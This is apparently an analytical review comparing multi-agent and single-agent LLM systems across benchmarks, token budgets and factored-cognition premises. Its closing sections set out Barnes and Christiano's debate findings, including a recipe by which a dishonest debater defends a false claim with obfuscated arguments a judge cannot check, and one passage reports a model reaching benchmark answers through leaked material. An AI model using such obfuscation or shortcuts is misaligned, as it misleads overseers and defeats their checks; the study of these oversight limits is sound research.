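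Raising the token limit from 2,000 to 10,000 hardly changed what a single Qwen3 agent did. An agent that stops early, like one whose context window is full, cannot use a larger budget, but several agents can keep working. A team may therefore give a better answer to someone who can afford the tokens, even if a single agent gives more accuracy per token at smaller budgets. This helps to reconcile the controlled tests with gains in production, such as the 90.2% gain that Anthropic reported.

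*WybeCoder* (2026) gives direct evidence that splitting a problem can make more compute useful. The system writes formally verified code, and one version splits each problem into subgoals and shares progress among its agents. With GPT-5 as the base model, the paper compares using extra model calls to extend one run with using them to start a second, independent run. Extending the run was better up to about 1,200 calls for the version with subgoals, but only up to about 22 for agents working sequentially.

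Subgoals are well suited to this because a program can check a proof of each one. Multi-hop questions have no such check, and the ensemble only matched the single agent even with its extra tokens.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate and mixture-of-agents use compute more efficiently than majority voting. In mixture-of-agents, each layer of models reads the previous layer's answers. Voting stopped improving at around 10 attempts and debate at around four agents, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five models in four layers. The reported advantage over voting conflicts with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, in which neither method beat voting with equal tokens on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Neither result applies directly to orchestrators, because the agents in both methods answer the whole question.

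### What a matched budget does not test

Equal thinking tokens do not mean equal compute, because that count leaves out the prompts, search results and messages that each agent has to read. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* reports that this input makes up most of the tokens in conversations with users. Counting it could make a team look worse, because several agents may read the same background. It could also make a single agent look worse, because that agent may have to reprocess its whole history at every step.

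A token budget also ignores time. Subagents that work in parallel may finish sooner than one agent that uses the same number of tokens.

Kim and colleagues used the same task prompts for every model and architecture, without tuning them for each. This makes the comparison cleaner, but working systems such as Anthropic's depend on that kind of tuning. The test may therefore underrate whichever would have benefited more from tuning, teams or single agents.

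Neither study tests inputs that are too long for one agent to read at once. Tran and Kiela's questions are a sentence or two long. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the agents gather information through tools, and the program cuts old history when the context window fills. For an input like the firm's million tokens of customer messages, the comparison is between ways of dividing the text, including a single agent that reads it piece by piece and keeps notes.

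## Whether splitting helps less as the base model improves

A test at equal compute compares splitting with not splitting on the same base model, so it cannot show how a better model would change the result. Better models may make splitting unnecessary. An agent that reads a long context accurately and searches until it finds the answer needs subagents less, while the work of instructing them and reading their reports remains. But better models could also gain more from splitting, because they get better at dividing the task, writing the instructions and judging the reports.

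Anthropic was more optimistic about splitting in June 2025, calling multi-agent systems "a vital way to scale performance" once intelligence reaches a threshold. It compared them to human societies, which it said have grown more capable much faster than individual people have because people coordinate.

The gain from using a team can shrink even if the orchestrator gets much better at delegating, because the single agent has improved too. Suppose a new model raises the single agent's score from 50 to 80 and the team's score from 60 to 85. The gain then halves, from 10 points to 5.

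### Smaller gains with Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the benefit of multi-agent systems shrinks as models improve. They studied nine multi-agent frameworks on 15 datasets, covering tasks such as programming, mathematics and travel planning. For three of the frameworks, they compared the gains developers had reported using ChatGPT to those using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

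HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. MetaGPT gives its agents the roles of employees at a software company. In Self-Collaboration, an analyst plans the code and a coder writes it. In this version of debate, the agents read a summary of all the solutions before trying again. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the share of the single agent's errors that the team removed.

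| Dataset and framework | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Errors removed | Gemini alone | Gemini team | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MetaGPT | 67.0 | 87.7 | 63% | 90.2 | 93.2 | 31% |
| MBPP, Self-Collaboration | 52.2 | 68.2 | 33% | 79.6 | 80.8 | 6% |
| GSM8K, debate | 77 | 85 | 35% | 93.8 | 94.6 | 13% |

The largest gain fell from 20.7 points to 3.0. (Gao and colleagues give the first figure as 10.7, which does not match their scores.) Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a team can add at most 6.2 points to a score of 93.8. But the share of errors removed also fell by at least half on each dataset, so limited room for improvement does not explain the whole decline.

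However, the results differ in more than the base model. The ChatGPT figures come from the frameworks' own developers, and Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the reported benefit of Self-Collaboration. They rewrote its prompts and removed its third agent, a tester, before running it with Gemini.

The paper's appendix allows a better comparison because it has results for the same framework with several models. The next table adds DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science programming problems, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Each cell gives the single agent's result and then the team's, in percent for DS-1000 and GSM8K and in problems solved out of 60 for AIME. The team uses Self-Collaboration on DS-1000 and debate on GSM8K and AIME.

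| Base model | DS-1000 | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 78.4 | 0 → 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 → 25.3 | 84.6 → 84.6 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.0 → 47.7 | 91.4 → 91.6 | 4 → 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.1 → 35.6 | 93.2 → 92.8 | 10 → 13 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 → 47.3 | 90.4 → 90.0 | 8 → 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 → 62.3 | 93.8 → 94.6 | 15 → 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 53 → 55 |

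The DS-1000 results fit the claim well. The four models that scored below 35% alone gained between 9.5 and 22.7 points, and the two that scored above 50% lost slightly. But the benefit may come from planning rather than from having two agents. In the paper's DS-1000 runs, the single agent wrote an average of 17 tokens per problem and the team wrote 156. A single agent told to plan first might have gained as much.

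On GSM8K, debate changed every model's score by less than one point. GPT-3.5 rose only from 78.0 to 78.4, although the original paper on the debate framework had reported a rise from 77 to 85 with ChatGPT. Since the original gain did not reappear with GPT-3.5, its absence with Gemini 2.0 Flash is weak evidence that debate helps less as models improve.

On AIME, the gain from debate rises and then falls as the base model improves. The two weakest models each solved one more problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved eight more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two more. Debate can do little for a model that almost never finds the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed only seven problems without it. Of these three datasets, only DS-1000 tests a division of labor, since debate does not split the problem.

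Gao and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with two older multi-agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, on 30 small programming projects, such as a chess game and a budget tracker. Gemini solved 24 alone, while ChatDev solved 10 and MetaGPT 11. The two systems' programs came from the traces that Cemri and colleagues had published, where GPT-4o wrote ChatDev's tic-tac-toe game, for example. The result therefore shows that a newer model alone can beat an older model in a team, but the comparison did not include a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents.

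The same caution applies to WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which Magentic-One completed 32.8% of tasks in 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 68.0% for a single agent with general prompts. It also lists two multi-agent systems that scored higher, at 74.3% and 71.6%, but differences in architecture prevent a direct comparison.

### The price of a team and a way to avoid it

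Even where the teams did slightly better, they used far more tokens. Across nine datasets, Gao and colleagues found that teams used between 1.2 and 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent and between 2 and 22 times as many output tokens. The highest input ratio came from the AIME debates.

Much of this communication was useless. When the researchers cut off the analyst's message to the coder at different points, only about the first quarter improved the code, and the stronger models did well without any message. Some messages did harm. In one programming run, a reviewer sent the coder a list of unlikely special cases, such as a string containing only spaces. In one debate, an agent found the correct answer, 55, but the summary left out its solution, and the agent changed its answer to 28 in the next round.

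Gao and colleagues propose saving money by sending a request to a team of agents only when a single agent seems unlikely to succeed. A model first rates each request's difficulty. On a mixture of GSM8K and AIME problems, this routing gave 2% better accuracy than always using the team, at half the cost. But the two sets are easy to tell apart, because GSM8K contains school problems and AIME contains competition problems. When the researchers asked the rater for a simple choice, it sent all 60 AIME problems to the team and all but 53 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems to the single agent.

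Their second method, a cascade, lets the single agent try first and calls the team only if a check rejects the answer. If the single agent succeeds on a fraction p of the requests, the average cost is

```text
cost of single agent + (1 − p) × cost of team
```

On AIME, Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 4,010 tokens alone and 81,159 in a team, counting output tokens twice because they cost more. It solved a quarter of the problems alone, so the cascade, which sends the team only the problems the model fails alone, used 4,010 + 0.75 × 81,159, or about 64,900 tokens, 20% less than the team. The saving grows as the base model improves, because fewer problems go to the team. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only seven of the 60 would.

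The cascade was also at least as accurate as either system on every dataset. On DS-1000 it solved 71.2% of the problems, while the single agent solved 62.9% and the team 62.3%. The cascade could not do worse than either system, because Gao and colleagues used the benchmark's own answers and tests as the check, so it succeeded whenever either system did. A programmer may have such tests, but a new mathematics problem comes with no answer to check against. With a perfect check, a second attempt would also have raised the single agent's score, but Gao and colleagues did not compare the cascade with a single agent given two attempts.

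### The same model alone and in a team on BrowseComp

Anthropic found in 2025 that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. This is a reason to upgrade the model before building a team of agents. But the finding doesn't show whether the better model gains less from a team. Answering that requires scores for each model alone and in a team, across several generations.

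BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, now has several such pairs. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from its system card, those for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The other pairs come from Steel.dev's leaderboard of developer-reported scores. All dates are in 2026.

| Model | Date | Alone | In a team | Gain in points | Errors removed | Token limit alone |
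|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | February | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 | 14% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 83.73 | 86.57 | 2.84 | 17% | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 84.3 | 88.5 | 4.2 | 27% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 88.0 | 93.3 | 5.3 | 44% | 10 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 84.7 | 86.6 | 1.9 | 12% | 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 90.4 | 92.2 | 1.8 | 19% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.5 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 33% | 10 million |

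Opus 4.6's gain of 2.84 points looks small. But the single agent had failed on only 16.27% of the questions, so the team removed

```text
(86.57 − 83.73) / (100 − 83.73) = 2.84 / 16.27 ≈ 17%
```

of its errors. The point gain and the share of errors can therefore give different impressions. In a team of four, GPT-5.6 Sol also gained 3.1 points on each of two other tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 88.8 to 91.9 and the team removed 28% of the errors. On SEC-Bench Pro, which asks for demonstrations of security flaws, the score rose from 71.2 to 74.3 and the team removed only 11%.

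With Opus 4.6, the team's lead over the single agent is 2.84 points, or 36 of the 1,266 questions, which is about twice the standard error if the two runs are independent. Anthropic corrected both scores after finding in March 2026 that the model had reached some answers in ways the test did not intend. It marked three of the single agent's answers wrong without rerunning those questions, but it reran 11 questions for the team with the leaked material blocked, and the team got eight of them right again. If the single agent had also had a rerun and got all three right, the gap would be 2.6 points.

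The gains do not clearly shrink as the models improve. A team removed the largest shares of errors for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which both scored 88 or more alone. All seven models gained from a team, even though they scored far above 45% alone, the level at which Kim and colleagues expected extra agents to stop helping.

But the multi-agent designs changed along with the models. Opus 4.6's orchestrator had no search tools and could only start subagents. Opus 5's best score came from ten agents that worked in parallel, messaged one another and all saw the full question. One acted as leader, but the group was closer to a team of peers than to an orchestrator with subagents. In a second design, a lead agent could search for itself and start subagents that saw only its instructions. It could also message them while they worked and wake them later for new tasks, which Anthropic's Research system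 could not do in 2025. This design gained 2.8 points over the single agent, about the same as Opus 4.6's simpler design. Better designs may account for some of the gains that seem to come from better models.

The teams probably also used more tokens. Opus 4.6's orchestrator had a limit of one million tokens and each subagent had a context window of 200,000, but the card gives no limit on the number of subagents. For Opus 5, each team member had a limit of one million tokens and the single agent had a limit of ten million. If these limits covered everything an agent used, a team of ten could use no more than the single agent. Anthropic still found that cost rose with the number of agents, so the team may have come closer to its limit. OpenAI also says that its four-agent mode uses more tokens to get better and faster results. None of these comparisons includes several independent attempts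 decided by a vote, so the gain from dividing the work remains unknown.

Steel.dev lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 91.5 working alone and has no team score for it. Although it is newer, it scores below teams of Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

These gains aren't directly comparable with the 90.2% gain from Anthropic's 2025 Research system, so the difference doesn't show that the benefit of subagents has collapsed. The 90.2% is a relative gain on an internal test whose scores are unpublished. Opus 4.6's relative gain on BrowseComp is 3.4%, and even a perfect score would have been a relative gain of only 19.4%. Anthropic's system also mixed two models.

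The single agent in these comparisons has also improved, and its program now lets it work much longer. With compaction, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 kept improving on BrowseComp as their token limit rose from one million to ten million, while the older Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit from a larger limit. At the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5. If teams of agents helped mainly because they used more tokens, as Anthropic suggested, a newer model can now get part of that benefit alone.

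### Learning to delegate

General ability alone is unlikely to make a model better at delegating. A model trained only on tasks it does alone has had no feedback on whether its instructions were clear or its subtasks well chosen. Training on delegation would provide that feedback, and experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that such training can work in small text-based environments.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested delegation on a larger scale by running its open model, Kimi K2.5, in an "agent swarm". On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4, and a single K2.5 agent that managed its own context scored 74.9. The swarm made 14% fewer errors than the single agent, a smaller reduction than for any other team in the table except Sonnet 5's. The swarm of its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 86.3 in April, but Steel.dev lists no single-agent score for K2.6, and the improvement may come mostly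 from a better base model.

Isolating the effect of learning to delegate would take four scores, for the model alone and in the swarm, before and after training. Even a large gap between the swarm and the single agent would not be enough. For example, if training raised the single agent from 70 to 75 and the swarm from 72 to 80, the gain from the swarm would have grown from two points to five. If both scores rose by five points, training would have made the model better at searching but not at delegating.

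*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 delegates better to subagents without instructions to do so. In 2025 Anthropic had to write rules for how many subagents a question needed. In the Opus 5 test with a lead agent, the lead could use all the search tools and start as many subagents as it liked, so it had to decide when to delegate. Opus 4.6's orchestrator could search only through subagents, so it didn't have to make that decision. The gain of 2.8 points suggests that Opus 5 judged reasonably well on these questions, but a version with written rules might have done better or worse.

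Results from the recursive systems are only weak evidence that delegation needs a capable model. Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but did not help Qwen3-Coder. This may be partly because Qwen3-Coder often wrote broken code, which a better model can avoid without being any better at dividing tasks.

### Accuracy, speed and reach

A team of agents can make an answer more accurate, deliver it sooner, or handle more material than fits in one context window, and these gains can change independently. Accuracy on a fixed test can't exceed 100%, so the gain in points must eventually shrink as the base model improves. A harder test can restore the gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13 percentage points from a debate on AIME but almost nothing on GSM8K.

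Speed has no such ceiling. Anthropic estimated that on BrowseComp a team of five Opus 5 agents was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent, and doubling the team to ten raised this only to 5.9 times. Five agents that divided the same work perfectly would be five times as fast, so the team of five must also have done less work in total or stopped sooner. The token limits may explain this, since the single agent's limit was ten million tokens, while each team member's was one million.

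Anthropic calculated these times by dividing each agent's tokens by fixed processing rates, adding the time its tools took, and using the slowest agent's total. This removes differences caused by busy servers. But if a lead agent waits for a subagent and then continues, the true time includes both agents' work, and the slower agent's total would understate it unless the waiting counts as tool time. OpenAI bases its time estimates for teams on the top agent only.

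ProgramBench compares speed more fairly, because the single agent and each team member had the same limit of one million tokens. The agents get a compiled program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. A team of five Opus 5 agents reached an average score of 0.6 in less than half the single agent's time. A lead agent with subagents was slower than the team of five for most of the run but finished with the highest score. Both multi-agent designs saved time by using more tokens than the single agent.

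A better base model does not obviously reduce the time saved by running agents in parallel. It may need fewer searches to answer a question, but several agents can still run any independent ones at once. When each step depends on the one before, splitting the work saves little time, however good the model is. The time saved also matters less to the user if the better model can finish alone in two minutes.

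Reach has changed the most, because single agents now have other ways to get past the context window. In 2025, Anthropic recommended multi-agent systems for information that exceeds a single window. By February 2026, one Opus 4.6 agent could work through ten million tokens on BrowseComp by summarizing its context whenever it reached 50,000 tokens. On ProgramBench, a single Opus 5 agent worked in five successive sessions, each starting with an empty context and the code from the session before. It passed 83% of the tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth.

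Context windows have also grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with everything kept in a one-million-token window, and 91.2 with compaction at 300,000 tokens, so it hardly needed subagents or summaries for this test. BrowseComp suits both methods because an agent can discard a failed search without losing the answer. An agent that has to compare every customer message with every other cannot discard messages as freely.

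A model also may not use all of its window well. On a test that asks for particular passages from a long text, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8 on inputs of 512,000 to one million. GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 and 74.0, so the newer model was better only on the shorter inputs. A text of 800,000 tokens may therefore still be worth splitting, even if it fits in the model's window.

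## Whether many limited calls can replace a more capable one

Anthropic and OpenAI built their 2026 teams from strong models, so the scores show what extra calls add to a model that is already good. Many calls to a weaker model might also do the work of one call to a better model, and for less money. The main obstacle is that errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects one, the chance that all the steps succeed is

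```text
0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%
```

A model that errs once in 100 steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. One that errs once in 1,000 has an even chance of completing 693, so a tenth of the error rate gets it only ten times as far. This calculation underestimates how far an agent can get in much ordinary work, where it can notice and fix mistakes or where they do no harm. But it fits tasks in which one wrong step spoils everything after it.

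### One move per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose a task of this kind, the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Meyerson and colleagues report that leading models attempting the whole puzzle alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate drops to zero.

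Each call in the MAKER system produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, and the program copies both into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out all moves before the previous one, so the context stays short throughout the run.

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that there are only two candidate answers and that each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped version. This is true of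 every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability of getting one step right is therefore

```text
P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

and if errors on different steps are independent, the probability of getting all s steps right is

```text
P(task) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)
```

The table gives the results for p = 0.99 and s = 1,048,575.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Errors per step after voting | Chance of a perfect run |
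|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from k = 3 to k = 4 votes increases the cost by a third and nearly triples the chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes. Without voting, a model would have to make fewer than one error in 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of finishing. Assuming two candidates is cautious, because wrong votes do less damage when they are spread over several answers.

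Voting is this cheap only when each call produces one move. If a call produces m moves, two replies support the same answer only when all m moves match. If each move is right with probability p, the whole reply is right with probability p^m. The cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive has p^(m − 1) in the denominator. With 1,000 moves per call and 99% accuracy per move, the run would cost roughly 23,000 times as much as with one move per call.

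### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a sample of single moves. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, so a more capable model had little advantage on this task. The error rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. They then estimated what each model would cost for a 95% chance of a perfect run. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest proprietary model by thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

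The run with gpt-4.1-mini used k = 3 and made every move correctly. The formula gives k = 3 only a 34% chance of this at 99% accuracy, but on most moves the model's error rate was about one in 1,000 replies, and at that rate the chance is 99.9%. With at least three replies per move, the run took over 3.1 million replies. Even if every reply had been only 256 tokens, the length of the shortest in the first round, the run would have produced about 800 million output tokens.

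A few lines of code can solve the same puzzle at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they wanted to test how far calls to a language model can scale. They also say that a single agent cannot produce the solution, which is true only if the agent is not allowed to write code.

The result also depends on errors being mostly independent. Voting favors the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some step, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and only 2% of the time with k = 10.

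To reduce such errors, the program discards replies that are malformed or longer than 750 tokens. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy should leave exactly one, and rechecked the position repeatedly until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they often went wrong on the same steps. When the researchers allowed long replies and repaired malformed ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding these replies removed some of the excess.

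One move, at step 10,241, still took 18 votes. On the third peg, disk 2 was at the top and disk 14 was at the bottom. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies counted as two different answers because they recorded the new position differently, which may have helped the right answer win. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. In a long task, one step that the model usually gets wrong would be enough to make the run fail.

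People also supplied the decomposition. The prompt tells the model to move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed order if the previous move did not involve disk 1, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Every step then has one right answer, which the model can work out from the position of the 20 disks. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to come up with a plan. The run therefore shows that many calls to a small model can match the reliability of a far more accurate one, but not that they can match its ability to plan.

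### A weaker model in charge

In October 2025, Cognition released SWE-1.5, a fast coding model below the frontier, and let it consult Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a tool. Yan calls the stronger model a "smart friend". SWE-1.5 did the work and decided when to ask for advice, whereas no model in the million-step run had to recognize that it needed help.

The advice made up for only a small part of the gap between the two models. SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when and what to ask, and Yan concludes that the weaker model set the limit on quality. Cognition found several partial remedies. The weaker model can be required to ask at least once per task, or whenever it meets a particular kind of problem, such as a merge conflict. It should send its whole context, because a selection may leave out what the stronger model needs. A broad question, such as what to do next, works better than a narrow one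 because it lets the stronger model decide what matters.

The stronger model, Sonnet, needed guidance too. If the weaker model asks about code that depends on a file it has never opened, the useful reply is to tell it to read the file and ask again, but by default Sonnet often made up a theory. Cognition got better results when Sonnet also gave advice the weaker model hadn't asked for.

Anthropic's 2025 Research system and the RLM runs with GPT-5 both used the stronger model as the orchestrator. A weak subagent only has to carry out an instruction, but a weak orchestrator has to detect difficulties that may be beyond its ability. The mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested are weak evidence against this arrangement, because their orchestrators were required to delegate and so never had to decide whether they needed help.

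Cognition had more success when both models were strong. Yan reports gains on the hardest problems when Claude and GPT models consulted each other. The choice between them then depended on which was better at a given job, such as debugging or writing tests. He expects that training can fix the arrangement in which a weaker model is in charge, and says the later SWE-1.6 already did better. This is a company's informal account of its own products, but it identifies a weakness that the million-step run could not reveal.

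### Whether a useful split exists

Factored cognition, the hypothesis behind HCH, assumes that a hard problem can be usefully split, that a node with limited context can find the split, that other nodes can do the parts without the wider context, and that the tree can detect or outvote errors.

The strongest support for the idea that a split exists is a theorem by Yang and colleagues, which guarantees one for every computable problem. But the split may not be useful. Anything a computer does can be broken down into operations on individual bits, and no one could plan a research project at that level. Meyerson and colleagues hope that most problems can also be split at an intermediate level, into small steps that still make sense in words. They leave open whether important problems lack such a split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

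Some knowledge may not break down into steps. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports on research into supervising AI through debate and distinguishes what a person or model knows by reasoning from what it has learned from many examples. A physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy because similar problems did, but someone who has not seen those problems cannot check this feeling step by step. Barnes and Christiano judge that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more cases than they can support with an argument that takes a reasonable time to write and that a layperson can verify step by step. This counts against the premise that many limited calls can replace a more capable one, though it is an impression from their experiments and not a measurement.

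Many of the successes with long inputs are not evidence for or against the premise that many limited calls can replace a more capable one. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, a recursive language model (RLM) hardly needed sub-calls. Looking up the board members of 70 companies divides so obviously into separate searches that success at it is not evidence about harder problems.

### Whether a limited node can find the split

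The most relevant evidence is a smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, in which gpt-4.1-mini had to split multiplication problems by itself. Several calls each propose a way to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers, and further calls vote on the proposals. The system splits each part the same way, down to a fixed depth, and votes on the answers as it combines them. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

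This resembles HCH more closely than most systems do, because the same modest model works at every node and chooses the splits. However, schools teach a standard method for multiplication, so the model may have remembered a split instead of finding one. The same is true of the Hanoi strategy, which models suggest most often when the prompt does not supply it.

The results on LongCoT-mini count against the premise. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than gpt-4.1-mini, needed hints before it used a split stated in the problem. SWE-1.5's trouble with its "smart friend" also counts against the premise, since choosing a good question to ask is a large part of splitting a problem. Both failures may be due more to lack of practice than to lack of ability.

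Training could provide that practice. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains one model to act at every node of the tree, again as in HCH. But it trains separately in each domain, and describes delegation that transfers between domains as a next step. Lyu and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for solving its subtasks does not teach it to choose the right ones. For example, an agent asked to explain a fall in a company's sales might earn a reward for correctly listing the company's competitors, although the cause was a broken website.

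Several of the most impressive results have no bearing on this premise because the model did not decide how to split the task. People decided this in the million-step run and in Ought's experiment with film reviews, and function definitions determined it for the small recursive models of Yang and colleagues.

Developers also limit their nodes differently from Christiano. The root of an RLM cannot read the whole input at once, but it is often one of the most capable models available. A system that works with GPT-5 at the root shows that a strong model can divide work while seeing little of the input, but not that a weak model could do the same.

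### Whether nodes can answer without wider context

The million-step run clearly supports this premise, because at each of more than a million steps, the current position alone was enough to determine the next move. The puzzle makes this easy because its entire state fits in one line, whereas the state of a programming project includes the code, the user's earlier requests and the reasons for rejecting other designs.

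Devin Review, which works best without the coding agent's context, also supports the premise to some extent. It does so only because the coding agent has the wider context and can filter Devin Review's suggestions.

Ought's experiments with film reviews count against the premise, because judges made mistakes when the evidence was scattered through a text they could not see. Cognition's finding that the "smart friend" model gave better advice when it received the weaker model's full context also counts against it. In both cases, a person or model had to choose what to pass on before knowing what would matter. A node in the stronger variant of HCH could ask for missing information, but it would first have to notice that something was missing.

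Tests that hide a single sentence in a long text don't show whether many limited calls can replace a more capable one, because whichever call receives the sentence can answer the question without the rest of the text.

### Whether errors can be detected or outvoted

Voting worked in the million-step run because the right answer to each step was the most common one, and because the program could tell when two replies agreed. Two good summaries of a report are rarely identical, so a program cannot count them as votes for the same answer by comparing their text. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which would add another source of error.

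Other systems caught errors with checks from outside the tree. WybeCoder could verify each proof with a program, and Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. These results show that splitting a task works well when such a check is available. They provide no evidence on whether nodes can catch one another's errors, which HCH requires.

The most serious objection to the premise that many limited calls can replace a more capable one comes from Barnes and Christiano's work on debate. In a debate, two debaters defend different answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Each breaks an answer into subclaims, the debate moves to one disputed subclaim, and the process repeats until the remaining point is small enough for the judge to decide directly. The hope was that a judge could settle a question whose full argument is enormous by following a single path through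 the tree of subclaims, because the honest debater would steer the debate toward the flaw in the other side's case.

Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller primes, although no one has found them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has such factors can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but finding out which would require progress on a problem that nobody can solve. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments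 of this form. The physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each in the same way, with a new uncertain statement every time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. An honest argument with 1,024 true claims looks almost the same, and the dishonest debater can object that it must contain an error somewhere.

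Voting does not help with such an argument, because repeating a call adds no information about the doubtful claim. It helps in the Hanoi puzzle because a model that errs on a step usually gets it right when asked again. If each of the 1,024 claims looks 99.9% likely to be true, a majority of calls will accept every one of them, including the false one, and the tree's final answer will be that F is true.

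The problem also affects trees that answer questions without a debate. A comment on Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent for iterated amplification, Christiano's method of training on answers assembled from subproblems. The subquestions may include some that the model does not know how to answer, and it is not always possible to tell such a tree from a good one without working through all of it. This also weakens a safety argument for very small steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that systems built from them would be easier to audit, but almost every step in an obfuscated argument passes inspection.

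### Replies to the obfuscated-arguments problem

One proposal in the comments is to have both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. According to the reply, this works only for arguments short enough to write down. The original hope was much broader, because debaters of unlimited ability could in theory settle questions whose arguments are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano now expect debaters of limited ability to settle only questions whose arguments a debater could produce in full and a judge could check. The trees in the theorem of Yang and colleagues can be far larger than such arguments.

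Another proposal is to debate whether an argument is obfuscated. An expert may well recognize obfuscation, but often through experience that is hard to justify to a judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a theoretical paper from June 2024, explains why the problem is hard to avoid. A computation that is short in a form an AI can follow may be impractically long in a form a person can judge. A debate therefore has to use the short form as a guide to the long one, and natural ways of doing this allow obfuscated arguments.

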